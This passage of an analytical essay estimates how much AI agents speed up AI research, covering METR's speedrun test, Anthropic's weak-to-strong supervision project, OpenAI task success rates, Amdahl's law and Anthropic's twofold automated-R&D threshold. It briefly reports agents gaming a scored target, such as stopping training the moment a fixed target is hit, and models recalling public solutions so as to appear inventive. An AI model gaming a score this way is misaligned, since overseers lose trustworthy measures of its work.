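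METR compares agents with people using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. It was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. With $3,300, Opus 4.8 and a person would each gain about 1.3%. With $10,000, a person would gain about 4% at METR's estimated rate, but Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%.

METR explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the low apples, so they beat people on small budgets. After that, spending more helps little, and a second run of the same agent mostly finds the same apples as the first. People are slower but can reach higher apples.

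The speedrun's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, reviewed the two best models' work. He would have accepted about 70% of their ideas, but only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One change he rejected stopped training at the first check where the model reached the target, which relies on the target being one exact value. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to the same few settings. It also found a delay in how the program loaded data and rebuilt that part, a change the maintainer called the "coolest one".

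The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, both models' expenditure horizons fall below $200. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR's agents ran experiments inefficiently, and METR thinks cheaper experiments would have saved money without raising the maximum speedup much. The agents' starting code also already contained some improvements made by AI, so fewer easy ones remained to be found.

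Newer models might do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR tested neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also tested only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might achieve more than either could separately.

METR had to discard earlier runs that started from a 2024 version of the code, because the models seemed to recall changes people later made to it. Claude Opus 4.7's output included a plan to apply "known speedrun improvements". Any test that uses old public code has this problem, since a model can appear inventive by recalling someone else's solution.

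Anthropic's test and the speedrun both involve making training code faster, but the best result was a 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's test and a 1.5% gain on the speedrun. Most of that gap is probably because the speedrun's starting code was already much better optimized. At AI companies, a script that a researcher wrote yesterday may be full of easy improvements, while experts have probably spent years improving the software for the main training run. Agents will therefore probably speed up many small experiments before they make the largest training runs much more efficient.

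### A research project with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a longer AI safety project in which a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another.

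The project measured how much of a performance gap each method recovered. The gap ran from the weak supervisor's own score to the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If these scores were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

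Two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000 at METR's wage of $150 an hour, before any compute, so the human and agent budgets were probably not very different. But the agents had about ten times as many hours, and people with that much time might have done considerably better. The result is still impressive, because a company can run many agents at once much more easily than hire ten times as many researchers.

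However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic offers to customers. One possible reason is that agents that can check a score many times will find methods that suit one set of models and data, much as the speedrun agents found tricks that suited one target. Someone would then have to work out which part of the method, if any, was generally useful. People had also chosen the problem and how to score it, and Clark notes that a researcher gave the agents an initial direction.

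### Choosing the next step

Researchers also make many smaller decisions during a project, such as which explanation to check first when a training run keeps crashing. To test how well Claude makes these decisions, Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed several Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI's or the researcher's next step was better.

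Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The comparisons covered only 129 moments, so each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments when the human researcher had gone wrong, so a model could win many of these comparisons just by suggesting something sensible. To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. The judge is therefore unlikely to simply prefer suggestions from AI, although it could still have a smaller bias.

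Whether the models or the researchers would choose better over a whole project depends on how often researchers go wrong. If researchers go wrong in half of their decisions, and the models choose better in 64% of those and 20% of the rest, the models would choose better in 42% of all decisions. For the models to choose better half the time, researchers would have to go wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions, which seems too often for competent people.

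Claude could still be useful as a second opinion. A researcher who is stuck could ask for suggestions and ignore the bad ones, if she can recognize them. But she would lose time if she followed Claude's advice when her own plan was good.

### Choosing the problem

None of these tests required an AI system to decide which problem was worth solving. Anthropic says that large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

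OpenAI asked its staff where the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, came from. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's November figures, says staff mostly credited people. Researchers who work on safety or the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas, though AI had helped carry them out. Some who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage, had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Staff also thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, but one doubted that this advantage would last long.

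People may be reluctant to credit a tool with their best ideas, so these answers could understate AI's role. The answers are also about the agents that helped build those models, and newer agents may contribute more. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

Clark agrees that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but he doubts that it needs to. He argues that new designs as important as the transformer, on which current language models rely, are rare. Between such designs, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If AI can do that work, progress could continue with few original ideas.

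The speedrun is a reason for caution about this argument. Its recent progress came from this kind of work, with no single contribution since January 2025 adding more than 8%, yet the agents soon ran out of good improvements. Small advances can still require insight, and Clark's argument would be stronger if newer agents could keep finding them for as long as people do.

### How agents do on researchers' everyday tasks

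Most research work doesn't come with a score. To see how agents do on it, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the tasks that its researchers actually gave them, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome. In its September report, success rates had generally risen between January and July, though people still often had to step in on the longer tasks. In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own:

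| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so the gain on a fixed set of tasks might have been larger or smaller.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the OpenAI data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimate for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools. For Google, it is about nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew slowly between June and October.

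This slow growth is compatible with the large gains in the table. METR's method for measuring time horizons assumes that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. Fitting such a curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month implies that the task length with 50% success rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, while the length with 80% success rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% values are extrapolations from just two points per month, though the October one happens to match Naam's estimate. This would mean that agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

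Anthropic reports a higher success rate, but the two companies' rates aren't comparable because a Claude model judged Anthropic's sessions, and Anthropic sorted them by difficulty instead of by how long they would take a person. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

Success depends on the kind of work at least as much as on its length. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. The Russian report adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*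 also mentions poorly planned experiments, and work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### Which parts of research are speeding up

An agent that often fails can still save time if its work is easy to check. Suppose Ana, the hypothetical researcher from earlier, gives an agent a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success. She spends half an hour checking the result and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed. On average, this takes her about 2 hours 7 minutes, so she saves almost an hour. If checking took more than about 1 hour 23 minutes, she would be faster without the agent. At March's success rate of 23%, the limit would have been about 41 minutes.

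Agents save the most time where mistakes are easy to spot. Researchers can quickly see whether a crashing program now works, whether a published result reproduces or whether a script runs faster. This work is very probably speeding up, as is monitoring training runs. The gain is smaller for complex software in which a hidden mistake could be serious. The gain is hardest to establish for choosing research directions, because a researcher may need months to find out whether a suggestion was good.

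OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is close to the lower estimates from METR's survey and the corrected figures for code at Anthropic. These answers are opinions and have the same weaknesses as other surveys. Asked separately about compute, the median respondent would give up only 30% of the team's supply, which suggests that many researchers would find it harder to lose compute than colleagues.

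## How much does faster research labour speed up AI progress?

Coding agents add labour, but research also needs chips, which agents can't supply. So if every researcher at a company gets twice as much work done, the company's research will usually advance less than twice as fast.

### When half the cycle is waiting

Ana, the hypothetical researcher whose coding agent cut her work on a project from ten days to six, also has to wait for experiments. Suppose the experiment for each project runs on the company's chips for ten days. The cycle then shrinks from 20 days to 16, so research goes only 1.25 times as fast. If coding took no time, the cycle would still take 15 days, because the rest of her work takes five. Even if all of Ana's work became instant, she would still wait ten days for each result, so the pace could at most double.

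This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer programs in the 1960s. If waiting takes up a share w of the cycle and everything else becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

The speed-up never exceeds 1/w, however large s becomes. The law applies to any step that AI doesn't speed up. If a colleague has to study Ana's results for a day before the company acts on them, that day also stays in the cycle and takes up a larger share of it as the other steps get shorter.

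Ana can start another project while her experiment runs. But if everyone at the company does this and the number of chips stays the same, the queue for chips grows, and eventually the company finishes no more experiments than before. After that, extra labour helps only if it makes each experiment more useful.

### Greenblatt's rule

Ryan Greenblatt's rule, which Kwa used to turn researcher uplift into a research speed-up, allows extra labour to keep helping. Greenblatt explains it in a post for Redwood Research:

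research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that if staff worked X times faster and had X times as much compute for experiments, research would go X times as fast. If compute stays the same, the speed-up depends only on the labour term. The uplift of 2.83 that Kwa derived from Anthropic's code would then make research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

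Greenblatt trusts the rule only for changes of less than about 30-fold. He is unsure of the exponents, and also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table compares the resulting research speed-ups with those given by Amdahl's law when half of the research cycle is spent waiting.

| Researcher uplift | Amdahl's law, half waiting | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
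|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 2.83 | 1.48 | 1.37 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.52 | 2.14 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 3.55 | 5.01 |

In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift at Anthropic was 1.55. At that level, it makes little difference which column is right. But at the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, whether AI has doubled the pace of research depends on which column is right.

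The gain in overall AI progress is smaller. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which AI help to researchers doesn't speed up. On that split, a fourfold labour speed-up makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3 times. Greenblatt believes the figure would be about 8 times under the AI Futures Project's more detailed model.

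### Can labour replace compute?

Greenblatt's exponents are judgements, and there is little data to test them. One approach is to see how companies respond when chips become cheaper relative to salaries. They should switch heavily towards chips if labour and compute can easily replace each other, but hardly change the mix if research needs both in fairly fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily one can replace the other from changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

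Research uses a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and only 10% into the final training runs of its models. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly released models, are similar. Companies evidently find experiments worth paying for, but these figures don't show how much research would suffer if each researcher could run fewer of them. A lot of this compute may also be wasted in ways that better planning could avoid.

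Spending also gives a rough idea of the labour exponent. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, each input's exponent is its share of the research budget. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which implies a labour exponent of about one third. An uplift of 2.83 would then speed up research only 1.41 times, and doubling its pace would take an uplift of 8. The estimate is old and covers the cost of individual models rather than research as a whole, but one third is closer to the bottom of Greenblatt's range than to his preferred value.

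*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. This is equivalent to a labour exponent of zero, so making researchers faster would not speed up algorithmic progress. The paper makes this assumption mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the model.

A thought experiment in Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests that faster research labour speeds up AI progress at least somewhat. They imagine a company with the same total compute as a present-day AI company but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a company with a huge automated workforce to make much more.

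The argument is stronger against an exponent of zero than against a ceiling. If Ana worked four times more slowly, her 20-day cycle would take 50 days, and research would go 0.4 times as fast. Greenblatt's rule gives almost the same figure, 0.47. If she worked four times faster, her cycle would take 12.5 days and research would go 1.6 times as fast, while Greenblatt's rule gives 2.14. People who agree about the slow company could therefore still disagree about the fast one.

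### Messy research and scarce chips

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that bottlenecks would tightly limit how much faster research labour speeds up AI progress. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI makes AI research twice as fast and eventually 100 times as fast. He argued that such speeds would be possible only if inefficient use of compute and the difficulty of writing code were all that held research back.

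According to Lambert, researchers look through data, develop intuitions and launch large training runs on a hunch. While working on a project called Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by gradually improving a score. He also points out that compute is scarce at all the top AI companies, so he doubts that they would let AI researchers freely spend billions of dollars' worth of it. Most of the companies' compute goes towards fairly predictable gains for the next model.

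Only some of this supports a low labour exponent. Looking through data and following hunches are labour, so a good estimate of researcher uplift already accounts for AI helping less with them. Lowering the exponent for the same reason would count the problem twice. Scarce compute is a separate limit, and it is a reason to lower the exponent. Lambert also predicted that AI progress would not visibly accelerate, but METR's November findings at Anthropic now count against that.

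People who expect looser bottlenecks reply that Amdahl's law assumes everyone keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. If labour becomes cheap and chips don't, Ana can use more labour to save chips. She can test an idea on a smaller model first, or write five versions of an experiment and run only the most promising. An agent can also check for bugs before a run begins. If bugs used to ruin one in four of her runs, catching them all in advance would give her four useful results instead of three, a third more from the same chips.

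But a company can remove such waste only once, and small experiments can mislead. For example, the supervision methods that Claude agents found in Anthropic's safety project didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest ones. If that is right, some improvements are mainly useful in large models, where they are most expensive to test. Adaptation is a good reason to doubt a hard ceiling at twice the pace, but compute still matters.

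### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for automated research and development. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating AI research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

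In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it counts only acceleration caused by AI, not acceleration from hiring more people or buying more chips. Doubling each person's productivity doesn't count either, because Anthropic expects that doubling the pace of progress would take a much larger productivity gain.

The April card did find that progress had sped up. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, it was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It also argued that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so that help would be little evidence about Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt thought this argument was backward. If weaker models had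 already caused a large acceleration, he would expect a stronger model to cause an even larger one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

In July, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Opus 5 that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, and substantially on well-defined tasks. It said the effect fell short of a sustained doubling attributable to AI and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the doubling in the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, but added that in its August Risk Report it had lowered its confidence in this, partly because of "early signs of potential acceleration".

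### How a fourfold gain can stay below the threshold

In April, Anthropic reported that its staff felt about 4 times as productive, but it estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Kwa quotes a stronger phrase, "well short of" a doubling. The July card contains almost the same sentence, but with only "short of".

Both estimates can be right, though on Greenblatt's numbers a true fourfold gain would put Anthropic close to the threshold of doubling progress. It would make research 2.14 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on whether "progress" means research alone or also includes gains from larger training runs. The July card refers to the pace of "our AI progress", which would normally include those gains. The September card refers at one point to "progress on AI R&D", which could mean research alone. A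 3.5-fold gain, less than the staff reported, would double the speed of research, but doubling overall progress would take a 5.3-fold gain.

If the staff overestimated their gains, the two figures are easier to reconcile. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 would make research about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. "Well short" would then be accurate regardless of what "progress" includes.

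Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. It didn't explain the calculation. If overall progress were uplift raised to a fixed power, that power would be about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 times as fast. Amdahl's law also requires an uplift of 40 for a doubling if slightly less than half of the cycle is spent waiting, but a fourfold uplift would then make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate and thought an uplift of 40 would far more than double progress. He asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it privately.

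An uplift of 40 would also make the threshold a poor early warning, because AI that made researchers 40 times as productive might already be able to replace most of them. Kwa thinks even an uplift of 3.5 would basically require automating more than 90% of coding. He also points out that companies keep adding compute, which doesn't count towards the threshold. If compute grew 8-fold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about 5.1 times as fast when AI help alone had doubled its pace. This calculation ignores that new ideas are getting harder to find.

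### Can outsiders check?

To test for a doubling, outsiders would need to know how fast progress would be without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to 0.8 times its old pace without AI, but is now 1.7 times as fast as before. AI has then more than doubled the pace, but a comparison with the past would show only a 1.7-fold increase. The April card nevertheless treats a steady trend as reasonably good evidence that AI isn't speeding up progress.

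Public data are also too imprecise to detect the doubling that Anthropic is looking for. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows across the whole training process, 3.5 times a year and 10 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the higher rate is about 1.8 times the lower one, so the gap between the estimates is almost as large as that doubling. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI agents for research.

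Anthropic has more detailed measurements but keeps most of them private. In July, it said this was for competitive reasons, and it redacted many of the measurements from the August report.

METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report using some non-public material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that material included some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. In April, Anthropic also gave external reviewers more detail about the advances it credited to people.

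The August report went through a weaker check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review but had not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic did ask Claude Mythos 5 whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model began its review by noting that it had a conflict of interest. Such a review might catch a careless omission, but it is a poor substitute for an independent one.

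METR's November assessment was a much more serious test. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed in METR's 1.9-fold figure, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, just below Anthropic's threshold. But the top of METR's range, a threefold speed-up, is well above that threshold.

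## Should partial uplift already shorten doubling times?

AI help can affect a capability trend long before it replaces researchers or reaches Anthropic's twofold threshold. All else equal, any research speed-up should shorten the doubling time at least a little. The size of the effect depends on how much AI progress comes from better methods rather than more chips.

### Adding up the growth rates

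Developers have multiplied the compute used in their largest training runs by 4 to 5 each year, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch figure of 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues also use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so reaching the same capability takes a third of the training compute it took a year earlier.

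Together, the two trends have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 13.5 each year (4.5 × 3). In natural logarithms, compute contributes 1.50 and methods contribute 1.10 of the 2.60 total, so methods supply 42% of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar figure, 46%, for software's share of growth in the time horizon.

Suppose the time horizon grows in step with this sum, and AI help speeds up only the methods. If the horizon used to double every seven months, the new doubling time in months is:

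7 × 2.60 / (1.50 + 1.10 × research speed-up)

A research speed-up of 1.1 shortens the doubling time to about 6.7 months, which would be almost impossible to notice. A speed-up of 1.77, Kwa's figure for Anthropic, shortens it to about 5.3 months. After a year at that pace, the horizon would be about 1.5 times as long as on the old trend. Shortening the doubling time to four months, the recent figure that Anthropic cites, requires a research speed-up of about 2.8. On Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to be more than six times as productive to achieve that speed-up.

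These figures are illustrative and rest on the assumptions that training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, that AI helps equally with all kinds of methods, and that a gain from better methods lengthens the horizon as much as the same gain from more compute.

There is some evidence that the horizon responds to compute in this steady way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where developers applied the same methods with different amounts of compute. Each 1% increase in training compute came with a horizon about 0.45% longer. At that rate, yearly growth of 2.60 would double the horizon every 7.0 months, which almost exactly matches METR's long-run trend. However, the comparison covers only two families, and the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

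### How fast do methods improve?

Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole training process. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates 3.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 37, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates 10 times a year. The highest figures, 16 to 60 times a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute.

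The table repeats the calculation for different rates, always starting from a seven-month doubling time and 4.5-fold growth in compute.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Share of progress from methods | Doubling time at a research speed-up of 1.1 | Doubling time at 1.77 | Speed-up needed for four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32% | 6.8 months | 5.6 months | 3.4 |
| 3 times | 42% | 6.7 months | 5.3 months | 2.8 |
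| 10 times | 60% | 6.6 months | 4.8 months | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 73% | 6.5 months | 4.5 months | 2.0 |

The faster methods improve, the more AI help matters. But even if better methods supplied all progress, cutting the doubling time from seven months to four would take a research speed-up of 1.75. Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic implies a research speed-up of about 1.3, which is too small to produce that change on any of these estimates.

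The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers pre-training up to 2023, while the higher ones also count later stages of training. MIRI's post measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute. Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, since followers can learn from the leader's model. Even similar estimates may not confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between roughly 3x and 4x a year, but one measures the cost of training models and another measures the price of using them. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared individual models directly, the yearly gain in capability from a fixed training budget varied 16-fold.

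The contributions of compute and methods are also harder to separate than the sum suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years, but at small scales the gain could be as low as 20-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute.

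This means that developers get some "algorithmic" progress by using an old idea in a bigger training run, and AI help doesn't speed up that part. If that part made up half of the 1.10, a research speed-up of 1.77 would shorten the doubling time only to about 6.0 months. Shortening it to four months would then take a research speed-up of about 4.6.

### Why a one-time boost fades

The doubling times so far show what happens when AI help first arrives. They would last only if research didn't get harder as methods improved. Economists often describe this difficulty with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

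yearly improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. For A to keep growing at a constant rate, effort has to keep growing too:

steady growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

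If λ and β both equal 1, efficiency is proportional to all the research done so far, so each doubling takes as much research as all the earlier ones combined. When research effort triples every year, efficiency therefore doubles every 7.6 months.

Now suppose AI suddenly doubles the pace of research but never improves after that. The next doubling of efficiency takes 4.4 months. The ones after it take 5.6, 6.4 and 6.9 months, gradually returning to 7.6. The doubling time lengthens because researchers, still working twice as fast, reach the harder problems sooner. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency is twice what it would otherwise have been and grows no faster than before.

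A one-time twofold gain in efficiency would be easy to miss on a chart of time horizons. It is worth about 3.2 months of combined progress in compute and methods, so the line would end up 3.2 months ahead of its old path with the same slope. Likewise, if the research speed-up jumped to 1.77 and stayed there, the horizon's doubling time would fall from seven months to 5.3 but climb back to about 6.5 within a year.

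If λ is below 1, fading back to the old slope takes longer, even when the return to research is the same. The model also leaves out the possibility that better AI raises research effort further, which affects whether the feedback can sustain itself.

Uneven help can produce another kind of temporary boost, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient, and improving that process further could never make training more than twice as efficient. Some methods also have natural limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. AI agents are best at work that a computer can score, so they may use up these limited gains quickly.

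### Help that keeps growing

A lasting change in slope requires AI help that keeps getting stronger. Suppose research effort would triple every year without AI, and the research speed-up doubles every year. Total effort then grows sixfold a year and, with a return of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually does too. Its logarithmic growth rate is then 63% higher than without AI (1.79 instead of 1.10 per year), and the horizon's doubling time settles at about 5.5 months. To keep it at four months through AI help alone, the research speed-up would have to grow about sevenfold every year.

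The effect depends on which kind of uplift doubles. If researcher uplift doubles every year, the research speed-up grows by a factor of only 1.46 a year under Greenblatt's rule. Steady algorithmic progress would then be about 35% faster, and the horizon would double about every 6.1 months.

The data suggest growth in roughly this range, though they cover very short periods. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. Under Kwa's simple model and Greenblatt's rule, those figures correspond to research speed-ups of about 1.29 and 1.77 respectively. At that pace, the speed-up would nearly double in a year. Technical workers in METR's survey reported slower growth, from 1.3 times as much value to 2 times as much over a year. If researchers' uplift kept growing at that slower rate, the horizon's doubling time would settle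 at about 6.4 months.

This suggests that the coding tools of 2024 and early 2025 had a small effect, because they provided little uplift and that uplift had not been growing for long. The faster growth in 2026 should be easier to see if it continues.

### The case that partial help must already show

Automation is gradual, so its effects should be too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI systems will be able to do most research tasks before they can do all of them, and that progress will probably speed up along the way. Researchers can concentrate on any tasks that still need people while AI does the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* similarly predicts substantial automation once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would bring month-long horizons sooner.

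On this view, if doubling times stay constant while companies report large gains, either the gains are exaggerated or they don't matter much for AI progress. A forecaster who expects automated research to transform the field should be able to point to an earlier, smaller acceleration.

The argument is right about the direction of the effect, but doubling times don't fall evenly as automation increases. Suppose AI takes over half of researchers' work without taking up any of their time, making them twice as productive. Greenblatt's rule and the sum for compute and methods then give an initial doubling time of about 5.9 months. The doubling time falls to 4.4 months if AI takes over 80% of the work, and to 3.4 months at 90%. Automating the first half of the work shortens the doubling time by about one month, while automating the next 40% shortens it by another two and a half.

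Forethought's estimates also suggest that early effects should be modest. It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and guesses that full automation might at first cut this to a month or two, a three- to sixfold speed-up. The 2.8-fold speed-up that would bring the doubling time of horizons to four months is close to the low end of that range. It would be surprising if tools that help with only part of the work already had so large an effect.

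A faster trend also wouldn't settle whether AI assistance is speeding up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes recent acceleration to reasoning models, an improvement in methods that people could have made without much help from AI.

### Could harder problems hide the help?

In the Jones model, research effort has to keep growing just to keep progress steady, so AI help may only be making up for the growing difficulty of research. That would require other inputs to grow more slowly, or research to get harder more quickly, than before. The old trend already includes the usual rise in difficulty, because companies kept adding people and chips fast enough to overcome it. If they still add them at the same rate, AI help comes on top and should make progress faster.

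For example, if adding more people and experiments only doubled research effort each year instead of tripling it, AI help would have to grow 1.5-fold a year to keep methods improving at the old rate.

There is no clear sign of such a slowdown in the inputs. Tadepalli cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 a year, and Kwa says compute is tripling every year. Weighted as Greenblatt suggests, these rates imply that research effort grows about 2.6-fold a year, only a little below the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume.

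Training compute could matter more because it contributes directly to progress. If its growth slowed from 4.5-fold to threefold a year, AI would have to make research about 1.37 times as fast to keep the horizon's doubling time at seven months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still shows training compute growing fivefold a year, but that is an average since 2020, so growth could have slowed recently. It also shows that quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Outsiders have little data on the training compute of newer models, so they can't rule out this explanation.

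### Was the help already in the trend?

Researchers have used AI tools for years, so some of the past trend may already be due to AI. If AI's help had always grown at the same rate, extending the past trend would include the future growth of that help. Progress would look steady even though it would be slower without AI.

This explanation can account for only a small effect. If the research speed-up from AI help had grown evenly from none in 2019 to 1.3 times in 2025, it would add only about 0.04 a year to the total of 2.60 in the Jones model with a return of 1. Without that help, the horizon would have doubled about every 7.1 months instead of every seven.

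Anthropic's records also suggest that AI's help grew unevenly, since code per person rose sharply only after coding agents arrived. AI may have contributed in ways that the amount of code doesn't measure, such as generating training data, which Forethought lists among AI's early uses. But most of the old trend's data points came before the jump in coding help, so the trend can't already include it.

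### The delay between research and release

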